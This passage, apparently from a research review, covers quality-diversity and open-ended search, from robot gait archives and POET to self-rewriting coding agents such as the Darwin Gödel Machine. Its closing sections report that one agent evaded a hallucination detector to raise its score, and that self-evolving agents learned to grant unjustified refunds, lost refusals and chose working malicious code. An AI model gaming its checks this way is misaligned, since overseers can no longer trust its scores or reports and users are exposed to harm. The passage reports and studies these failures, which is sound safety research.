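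The estimates of how much a partner knew were off by 0.27 on average, more than five times the width of a cell (0.05). The researchers suspect that the measurement disturbed the behaviour. A partner that receives different hints plays differently, so it no longer matches the descriptor recorded when it played with a copy of itself.

That experiment chose among existing players and did not train a new one with the varied partners. Fictitious Co-Play (2021), a method from DeepMind, trains a new agent with separately trained partners and earlier, less skilled versions of them. In the kitchen game Overcooked, this agent scored higher with human partners than agents trained only with copies of themselves did. The variety among its training partners comes from random seeds and skill levels rather than a quality-diversity search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) trains agents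 against a population of opponents in laser tag and car racing, but these competitive games don't test cooperation.

### Fallback behaviours

For safety, a repertoire offers an option between continuing with a failing policy and shutting down. The damaged robot walks more slowly but still gets home. This works only if the system detects the failure. In the 2015 experiment, a camera on the robot measures its speed, and recovery starts when the speed drops below a threshold that the user sets. A fault that does harm without slowing the robot would not trigger recovery.

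Trying out alternatives can also be dangerous. A gait that topples a small robot in a laboratory does little harm, but the same fall next to a person could injure them. URSA addresses this by having the user define safe states, such as standing upright, in advance. It excludes behaviour outside those states from the repertoire and trains the policy to avoid it. Kim's cautious selection lowers the chance of a bad choice but doesn't guarantee safety.

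### Disagreement as a warning sign

Several policies might also expose an objective that training left unclear. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. When the coin later appears in the middle, an agent may skilfully avoid the monsters but run past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues formally that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training, the resulting agent may pursue the wrong one.

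A single agent's uncertainty is a poor warning that it has learned the wrong goal. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help whenever it was unsure of its next action. The agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. Their analysis suggests that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all, since it could earn the reward during training without representing it.

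Two policies with different goals would behave differently as soon as they saw the moved coin. The experiments that test this idea use diversity methods other than quality-diversity search.

The closest test is that of Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, first learned which training situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 new levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards there, and produced two hypotheses about the true reward. One matched going right and the other matched getting the coin. A person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the coin. The agent then trained on that hypothesis. Over 50,000 levels, the results were:

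| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent barely beat one that always moves right, which gets many coins by running into them. ACE did clearly better, but it still missed more than a quarter of the coins. It also needed images from levels where the coin had moved, because without them nothing would have distinguished the two hypotheses.

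*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a similar approach for classifiers. If all the training pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand, a classifier could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. The paper's method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, which must all be right on the training pictures but make statistically independent predictions on new, unlabelled ones. Independence is a better target than maximum disagreement, because an output that always predicts the opposite of another still relies on the same feature. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the outputs differ most, such as a cow on sand, and keeps the output that gets them right. In tests where the misleading feature matched the correct label in every training example, DivDis with 4 labels from the new data beat two other methods that used 128.

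Training several models in the usual way is less reliable, since all of them may pick up the same simple feature, but their disagreements can still be useful. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports meaningful disagreement among ten reward models (networks that score a language model's answers) trained on the same data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains language models to produce pairs of answers on which reward models disagree. This training raised the share of pairs that exceeded a set level of disagreement from 10% to 33.7%. Developers can therefore search for disputed cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in use.

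An archive from MAP-Elites would be awkward to use as an alarm because its policies behave differently by design, even in familiar situations, so disagreement among them is normal. The alarm needs policies that agree wherever the training data determines the right behaviour and differ only where it doesn't. One could look for such policies by choosing a descriptor that measures behaviour in unfamiliar situations and keeping only policies with near-perfect fitness in training. That still requires examples of the unfamiliar situations, as ACE and DivDis do.

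Other methods are designed to remove the ambiguity during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) chooses training levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve, which favours levels where the two goals conflict. In simple grid worlds, this was more robust than training on random levels. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on a range of possible rewards, so that its behaviour covers each plausible objective.

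### Shared faults and the choice of a policy

The same fitness function selects every policy in a repertoire, so a fault in that function can affect them all. URSA has a mild fault of this kind: its reward for walking forwards penalises sideways drift and turning too weakly, and its gaits stray from a straight line. Kumar and colleagues warn that SMERL, too, is only as dependable as the match between the reward and what the designer wants. In CoinRun, an archive might contain policies that jump high, stay low or wait for monsters to pass, but that all run past the coin when it has been moved.

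Using a collection also requires choosing which policy to run. The damaged robot and SMERL choose by trial, using the same kind of performance measure that guided training, so a fault in the measure affects both training and the choice. In Hanabi, the archive often contained a better partner than the generalist, but the player couldn't tell which. A person can supply the missing information, as in CoinRun, where one answer was enough to decide between two hypotheses. Singling out one policy from an archive of 13,000 would take at least 14 yes-or-no answers, even if every question ruled out half of the remaining policies.

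## From a fixed archive to open-ended search

MAP-Elites can fill each empty cell only once. The six-legged robot's grid had 15,625 cells, so the search could find at most 15,625 kinds of gait, however long it ran. After that, it could only improve the gaits it had, by less and less as they approached the best that the robot's body allows. The task also never changes. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes quality-diversity search from open-ended search on this basis, because quality-diversity search does not keep inventing new problems.

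The robots that drifted in the maze without outer walls showed that more room does not solve this. A useful definition of open-endedness has to exclude endless change like theirs.

### A definition based on prediction

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can predict. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which could be policies, designs or proofs. The observer studies the first t of them and then predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

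Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The first condition requires that, for an observer who stops studying at time t, every later artefact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. The second condition requires that studying more of the history always improves the prediction.

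Suppose the loss is T − t. An observer who has studied 10 artefacts has a loss of 10 on the 20th and 20 on the 30th, so novelty holds. An observer who has studied 25 has a loss of 5 on the 30th, rather than 20, so learnability holds too.

The result depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. The result also depends on the loss, which determines what features of an artefact matter, much as the descriptor does in an archive.

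The definition requires the loss to keep rising but allows the rises to be tiny. A loss that goes from 0.5 to 0.67 to 0.75 and on towards 1 meets the novelty condition for ever, although the later artefacts are hardly more surprising than the earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley's worry about trivial novelty therefore still applies unless someone chooses the loss well.

No experiment can check infinitely many artefacts, so Hughes and colleagues also call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions for open-endedness up to some time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world. It kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before novelty began to level off.

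### Noise, a full grid and a growing science

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty test. Suppose each pixel takes one of 256 brightness levels at random. Once an observer has learned that all levels are equally likely, the best possible prediction leaves 8 bits of uncertainty per pixel in every later frame, so no frame is harder to predict than the others. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, the frames may stay surprising, but they fail the learnability test because the old channels give no information about the next one.

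In a MAP-Elites run, the artefacts could be the successive states of the archive. While the grid is filling, the run may well be open-ended to an observer, because new regions appear and the gaits already found give some idea of what their neighbours will look like. Once every cell holds the best solution it can, the archive stops changing. An observer who has seen it can then predict every later state perfectly, so the run no longer meets the novelty condition. A grid is therefore at most finitely open-ended.

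A growing science comes much closer. A paper on quantum mechanics would baffle a physicist who stopped reading in 1900, and one on quantum computing would baffle them even more. A physicist who had read up to 1990 would find a quantum computing paper from 2000 much easier to anticipate. Strictly, though, the learnability condition requires every additional artefact to help predict every later one. Real science meets this condition only roughly, because a new catalogue of beetles does not help anyone predict a paper on black holes.

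Human memory also sets a limit. Hughes and colleagues describe someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles who eventually forgets what a derivative is and can no longer follow the article on the chain rule. Science stays learnable for people partly because they compress it into theories and textbooks. (Learnability also matters for safety, since people can't oversee results they can't follow.)

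Science also generates its own problems, because answering one question usually raises others. The systems below are designed to reproduce this by changing the problems along with the solutions.

### POET: obstacle courses that grow with the walkers

POET pairs each problem with a policy that is learning to solve it. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, the problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground, and the policies control a two-legged walker. The search starts with flat ground and an untrained policy, then repeats four steps:

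1. **Mutate.** At intervals, POET picks courses on which the paired policy scores at least 200 and changes them slightly, for example by raising the stumps or widening the gaps.
2. **Filter.** It runs the parent course's policy on each new course and keeps only courses with a score between 50 and 300. A score of 20 means the course is too hard for now, and 320 means it is too easy. Courses that differ most from earlier ones have priority. When the population is full, the oldest course retires.
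3. **Train.** It improves every policy on its own course by testing 512 slightly altered copies and moving the parameters towards the better ones.
4. **Transfer.** At intervals, it tries the policies from all the other courses on each course, both as they are and after one training step. If one of them beats the current policy, a copy takes over.

A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230. To see whether the detours were necessary, the researchers took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same optimiser. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough hills and 13.6 on one with tall stumps. A walker loses 100 points for falling over, so these walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle. A planned curriculum that led step by step from flat ground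 to the target course often succeeded on the easiest class of targets, but fell well short on the two harder classes.

One pair of courses shows how transfer helps. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it on a course with small stumps kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it scored 349. With the same amount of training, the crouching walker scored only 309.

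Such transfers were common. In each of three runs, POET made about 19,000 attempts to replace a course's policy, and about half succeeded. In three runs without transfer, it solved no courses in the hardest class.

The comparison with direct training favours POET in two ways. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, and POET can't be directed at a course that someone else has chosen. The planned curriculum also received only as much training as POET had used on the target's line of ancestors, which leaves out POET's training on all the other courses. The results are good evidence that some courses need unplanned stepping stones, but weaker evidence that POET is an efficient way to solve any particular problem.

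### When do the courses run out?

The original POET described each course by a short list of obstacle settings, so it could not produce new kinds of obstacle. Wang and colleagues instead generated the ground with a small neural network that gives the height at each point and can grow more complex during the search. This required a measure of novelty that did not refer to specific obstacles such as stumps or gaps.

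Their measure compares how courses rank the walkers. In this example, the best walker gets a rank value of 0.5 and the worst gets −0.5:

| Course | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C | Rank values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 280 | 220 | 150 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Slightly rough | 210 | 160 | 90 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Stumps | 70 | 130 | 200 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The slightly rough course lowers every score but keeps the order, so its distance from the flat course is 0 and it does not count as new. The stumps reverse the order, which gives a distance of √2, or about 1.4. On the original kind of course, this measure produced as much variety and difficulty as the hand-made measure. It took 82% more computation, but it works for any problem on which agents can be scored.

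Wang and colleagues also proposed tracking progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far and that the system eventually solved. This count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds in the original POET, but was still rising in the enhanced version when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds. Wang and colleagues expect it to flatten eventually, because a walker with a fixed body can cross only so many kinds of ground. Hughes and colleagues likewise consider POET open-ended only until its agents can solve every possible terrain.

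### Opponents as a source of problems

An opponent that keeps improving also poses new problems, without anyone having to design a course. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human observers. During training, its successive policies played moves that experts would have thought unlikely, yet people could improve their own play by studying them. However, AlphaGo's open-endedness is limited to one game.

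Two sides can also keep changing without making overall progress, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each new strategy beats the last one and loses to an older one. Someone who has seen the whole cycle can predict the next turn, so this is not open-ended either. Keeping a varied set of past opponents makes such cycles less likely.

An algorithm called GAME does this for both sides of a contest. In a game of cat and mouse, it starts with a set of random mice and fills a separate archive of cats for each mouse. It then picks a set of cats from all the archives to be the fixed opponents for the next generation of mice. The two sides continue to alternate.

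Picking the opponents is difficult because a cat may score well only by facing a weak mouse. The original GAME picked cats that behaved differently from one another, without accounting for the strength of the mice they had faced. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, first make every cat in the archives play every mouse in the current set. They then rank the mice from easiest to hardest for each cat, an idea borrowed from Enhanced POET. Finally, they group cats with similar rankings and keep the cat with the best average score from each group.

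They compared the final sets from all the methods in one large tournament. In cat and mouse, the best cat from the new selection method won 57% of its games, against 42% for the best cat from the original method and 40% for the best from random selection. They also tested how well each set could do if the most suitable cat were chosen for each mouse. For every mouse in the tournament, the new method's set typically had a cat that could catch it, whereas at least one mouse could escape every cat in the original method's set.

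The gain in variety was less consistent. Anne and colleagues measured how many kinds of challenge each set posed to its opponents. The new method covered more of them than the original for both the cat (58% against 48%) and the mouse (62% against 47%), but in the video game Pong it covered fewer for the left-hand player (40% against 54%). The tournament included only the final generation of each run, so it doesn't show whether the two sides were still producing new strategies or had begun to repeat old ones.

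MAESTRO, a method in Samvelyan's thesis, chooses opponents and levels together. The hardest opponent and the hardest level, each considered alone, do not necessarily make the hardest combination, so MAESTRO keeps a separate store of difficult levels for each opponent. As training went on, the levels it chose had more walls in laser tag and more sharp turns in car racing.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

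A task can be new, solvable and still not worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that endlessly arranges silverware in slightly different ways. Formulas for measuring how interesting a task is tend to fail because a search finds trivial ways to score well on them. OMNI instead uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, because the model has learned from a great deal of human writing about what people find interesting or dull.

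OMNI first estimates learning progress, the difference between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the agent's success rate on a task. The difference is close to zero for tasks that the agent has mastered and for those it can't do at all. OMNI then gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent does well, and the model labels the others as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the chance of training on a boring task by 0.001.

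In Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 1,023 impossible ones and 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood. If the interesting and boring tasks all had equal learning progress, the boring ones would take up 86% of the training. With the language model's labels, that share would fall to 0.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 invented the tasks as well. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs:

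| Choice of tasks | Crafter, all | Crafter, interesting | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

OMNI learned more tasks even when boring tasks were counted. But Crafter was a fairly easy test of judgement, since it takes little insight into what will matter later to recognise that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting one. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew tasks at random, and these were often too hard, so part of OMNI's lead comes from GPT-4 suggesting feasible tasks. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a search optimises against it, and suggest updating the model with human feedback.

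The tasks in these experiments still had to fit a world that someone else had built. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) let language models write the world as well. One model reads a few similar tasks from an archive, including failed ones, and proposes a new task in words. Another writes code for the simulated scene, the reward and a check for success. A model then judges whether the result is interesting compared with the most similar tasks in the archive. If the task passes, an agent trains on it, starting from the policy for the closest task already solved. If the agent fails, a model can revise the task, for example by removing obstacles.

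In one OMNI-EPIC run, a simulated robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and then a bridge with moving segments. The system combined the two into a new task, which the robot learned by starting from its policy for the moving bridge. The robot completed 16 tasks in this run and failed 6, and the system rejected one other task as uninteresting. In a survey of 50 people, respondents agreed 72.7% of the time with the automatic check on whether the robot had succeeded. The archive could therefore record many failures as successes.

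A longer run of 200 rounds produced a much wider range of tasks, from kicking balls at moving targets to retrieving objects from other rooms. But this run involved no training and relied on the assumption that the robot could learn every task, so it is evidence only that the proposed tasks were varied.

Removing either the archive or the judgement of interest lowered both the variety of tasks and the number of new, interesting tasks the agents solved. The second measure is partly circular, because a language model also determined which tasks counted as interesting. OMNI-EPIC is also limited to one physics simulator. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a future version could write its own simulators, which would in principle allow any environment a computer can run.

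### A grid whose fitness keeps moving

A fixed grid can keep changing if the fitness of its contents depends on a learner that improves. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, use a MAP-Elites archive to store maths problems for training a language model. The cells are problem settings, such as professional, scientific or recreational. The fitness of a problem is its learnability for the current model (a narrower meaning than in Hughes and colleagues' definition):

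learnability = p · (1 − p)

A problem's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves it. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the model solves the problem half the time, and is 0 when the model always or never solves it. If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, the problem's learnability falls to 0.09, and a new problem can replace it in its cell.

The model being trained also rewrites the problems. It can move a problem to a new setting, add an irrelevant sentence or change the mathematics. In one example, fog covers 9 miles of a city every 256 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to cover 72 miles. The answer is 2,048 minutes. In the mathematical variation, the fog starts faster and slows steadily to half its speed, so the model has to work out a new answer, 384 minutes.

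Röpke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, in four ways. The table shows its accuracy in per cent after each. The first three tests use school-style word problems of increasing difficulty, similar to the starting problems, while MATH-500 uses a different kind.

| Training | Basic | One or more added clauses | Hardest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 77.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
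| Random original problems | 85.4 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 |
| Archive, original problems only | 87.6 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 63.2 |
| Archive, new settings | 94.1 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Archive, all changes | 94.1 | 83.7 | 65.5 | 69.6 |

The third row matters most for judging the archive. When the archive held only the original problems, training on those selected by learnability left the model worse than no training at all. The model improved when the archive also included rewritten problems. The gains were clear on the two easier tests, but the gain on MATH-500 was 1.6 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. These results give little evidence that the model improved on problems very different from the original ones.

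The supply of good problems also became a bottleneck. Röpke and colleagues used a stronger model to check the problems for errors. Before training, 22% of the problems were invalid when the model changed only the setting, and 44% when it could make all three changes. After training, the figures were 36% and 37%. Problems with high learnability scores were more likely to be valid for the untrained model, but the highest-scoring problems were more likely to be invalid for the trained models.

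A flawed problem can score as ideal on this measure, for example if its stored answer is wrong and the model gives that same wrong answer half the time. Röpke and colleagues suspect that new, correct problems become harder to write as the model improves, so a larger share of the problems it writes are flawed. Training rewards the model only for solving problems, so its ability to write them falls behind its ability to solve them.

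### Does superhuman AI need open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman system must be open-ended. Such a system would, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any person, and they take this to include discovering new knowledge. Its discoveries would have to surprise people and still make sense to them afterwards, and these are the two conditions in their definition of open-endedness.

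Hughes and colleagues then argued that training on a fixed collection of data can't produce such a system. Once an observer has learned the patterns in the data, a model that reproduces them is no longer surprising, just like the television once its noise is familiar. A collection that taught discovery would be hard to assemble in advance, because written records rarely show how ideas developed. The system therefore needs to form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results. Hughes and colleagues expected the gains from more passive data to level off soon. They thought language models could supply what open-ended search had lacked, because they can propose variations and judge which are interesting.

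The first part of the argument conflicts with Hughes and colleagues' own definition of open-endedness. A system could outperform people at everything while producing work that nobody can follow. Such a system would fail the learnability condition for human observers, so it would not be open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues reply, in effect, that it would be neither safe nor useful. That is a good reason to want open-endedness, but it doesn't make open-endedness necessary for superhuman intelligence.

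The argument about fixed data applies only to an observer who can model all of the data, and no person can. A model's output also depends on its prompt and on any tools it uses, and Hughes and colleagues accept that this weakens the argument. Mathematicians are still deriving new theorems from a few axioms, which are a very small fixed dataset.

By late 2026, language models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Röpke and colleagues note that most methods for training models to reason still use fixed sets of problems. Developers don't publish full training details for their strongest models, so outsiders can't rule out that some of these models generate their own problems during training. Still, the mathematical results make it hard to argue that every superhuman discovery requires a training loop like POET's. They fit better with a weaker part of Hughes and colleagues'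 case, since reasoning models learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, one of the routes beyond passive data that the group recommended.

People also did much of what an open-ended system would have to do for itself. Mathematicians had posed the famous problems and decided they mattered, and developers train each new model on data that includes recent discoveries. If people and models count as one system, it is open-ended in the way science already was. But then almost any progress would confirm the theory, and it would no longer give much guidance on how to build AI.

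The claim is easier to test for a system that has to keep making discoveries without people. One could give two copies of a model the same amount of computing power, freeze one and let the other train on problems it invents, then see which stops making discoveries first. DéjàQ is a small step towards such a test, but it ran short of valid problems. Self-modifying systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine let coding agents rewrite their own code, but people still choose the tasks that measure their progress.

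## Agents that rewrite themselves and keep an archive of versions

AlphaEvolve and similar searches use a language model to improve programs, but they do not change the code that runs the model. A self-rewriting agent edits that code too. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code that supplies the model's prompts, stores its memory and lets it run commands and edit files. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improving agents into those that change the model and those that change the scaffold. Changing the scaffold is usually faster than changing the model, and easier to undo.

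The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, modified its own problem-solving rules, but it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove bad rules. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The agent changes its own code, and a coding benchmark measures how well the new version works.

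### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The archive starts with a single coding agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature that might have helped.
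3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The search tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the search discards it.

A simplified version of the rule for choosing parents divides each agent's score by its number of children plus one:

| Agent | Score | Children | Score ÷ (children + 1) | Chance of selection |
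|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 9 | 0.05 | 12.5% |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 50% |

The best agent is the least likely to be chosen here, because the search has already tried nine changes to it. Every agent in the archive still has some chance of being chosen.

Unlike a MAP-Elites grid, this archive has no behaviour descriptor or cells, and agents don't compete for places. A child enters even if it scores worse than its parent and works in almost the same way. Only the rule for choosing parents encourages variety, by spreading the search over different branches of the family tree.

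The language model stays frozen throughout, so all the improvement comes from the scaffold. The agents also can't edit the search procedure, which includes the choice of parents and the rule for entering the archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at modifying itself, since its own scaffold is code.

### What the 2025 runs found

The runs lasted 80 rounds and used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

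During the search, Polyglot scores came from a sample of tasks, where the improvement looked larger, from 14.0% to 38.0%. The starting agent scored about the same on the sample and the full benchmark, while the winning agent scored 7 points lower on the full benchmark. Luck probably inflated the winner's score on the sample, as it does for some elites in a MAP-Elites archive.

The agents changed their own code to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single string instead of rewriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a language model choose the best. The changes also raised scores with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the final one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%.

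The family tree gives some direct evidence of stepping stones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also removed each main component in turn. In one comparison, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improved agents never worked on the next version. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the search had no archive and always modified the latest version that could still edit code. One bad change then made every later improvement harder. Both did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. The second comparison shows that it helps to be able to return to earlier versions. But a search that always returned to its best version could do that too, so the comparison is weaker evidence for keeping a large and varied archive.

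In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine's final SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best open-source agent with officially checked results, but worse than the best closed-source agents. As of late 2026, coding agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores are therefore best read as evidence about the method, not about current coding agents' abilities.

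### Judging an agent by its descendants

A high-scoring agent isn't necessarily a good parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, compared the scores that earlier methods use to choose parents with how well the agents' descendants turned out. The correlations were only 0.27 to 0.44. Their own system instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants:

value of an agent = tests passed by it and its descendants / tests taken by them

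Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its three children pass 12 each. Combining their results gives A a value of 66/240, or about 0.28. Agent B passes 24 of 60 and its two children pass 33 each, so its value is 90/180, or 0.5. The search will usually choose B as a parent, even though A has the higher score. This measure had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks. Like the "curiosity score" for choosing parents in MAP-Elites, it can't yet be used to distinguish good new agents from bad ones.

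The Huxley-Gödel Machine also treats creating and testing agents as separate decisions. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new child a batch of tests straight away, even if the child fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after each test whether to test another agent or create a new one. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% and 50.0% for two earlier methods, and used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

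Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that knowing each agent's true long-term value would be enough to make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The result assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests are repeatable and that only the final agent matters. The real system only estimates this value, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure turns the benchmark logs into instructions for the next change. That procedure was designed for coding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that solves tasks and the part that modifies agents into one program, and let the program edit all of it. On Polyglot, this did about as well as the original system. The bigger differences came in two other areas: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and writing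 reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, on test tasks the agents hadn't seen:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents without self-improvement | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
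| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, so the main gain is that nobody had to adapt the system. The starting agent's scores of zero on paper review also exaggerate the progress. It failed because its answers were in the wrong format, not because its language model knew nothing about papers.

Some versions built a record of past scores and a store of conclusions. According to one note, a change had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers and cut its accuracy from 61% to 52%. The next version tightened the criteria for rejection.

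To test whether such habits carry over to a new task, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had agents grade solutions to olympiad maths problems. They froze the part of the agent that makes modifications and let it improve the grading part for 50 rounds. The score rose by 0.62 with a modifying part from the earlier runs, but didn't rise at all with the original one. When the agents could keep improving both parts for 200 rounds, a fresh start reached 0.61 and a transferred agent 0.64, which is not a significant difference. The transferred skills gave the agents a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that improvement keeps accelerating.

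In the main runs, agents still could not change the tests or how parents were chosen. Letting them edit both would make the system more fully self-modifying, but would also let an agent change the standard for its own success.

The approach has spread beyond the group that started it. The University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, Meta worked on *Hyperagents* with several universities, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine comes from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), from two Chinese universities and one in Singapore, borrows the rule for choosing parents and uses it to design optimisation algorithms. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) presents another self-improving coding agent.

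### What the developers checked

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran all agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can affect, with strict time limits. They monitored the code changes and kept the full family tree so they could trace a change to its origin. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. The *Hyperagents* experiments took similar precautions, gave the agents no general access to the internet, and hid the final test tasks from them. Hiding these tasks stops agents from learning the answers but not from gaming the scores used during the search.

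A side experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to reduce hallucination, a language model's tendency to make things up. One agent raised its measured score by evading the hallucination detector without fixing the problem. This is specification gaming, and an archive does not protect against it, because a higher score makes such an agent more likely to be chosen as a parent for new versions.

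A coding benchmark also doesn't measure whether an agent still refuses harmful requests. Most of the evidence on this comes from other kinds of self-evolving agent.

### Safety before and after self-evolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that change by retraining their language model, adding to their memory, making tools, or rearranging their workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). Models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves were less safe after training than before in every comparison.

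To test the effect of memory, researchers had a coding agent based on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and write down useful strategies. They then asked it to write harmful code. With the new notes but no change to the model itself, the agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Safety can also decline suddenly. In a simulated customer service job, an agent stayed safe for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to link refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed.

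The workflow test comes closest to an archive because the method it used, AFlow, keeps a tree of earlier workflows and searches it for better ones. After 20 rounds on ordinary coding tasks, refusals of harmful requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three answers and picked the best. On harmful requests, the most complete answer was often the most dangerous. In one case, the workflow chose a program with working malicious communication over one that only simulated it. This explains how a change that helps with coding can also reduce safety, though it describes only one optimised workflow.

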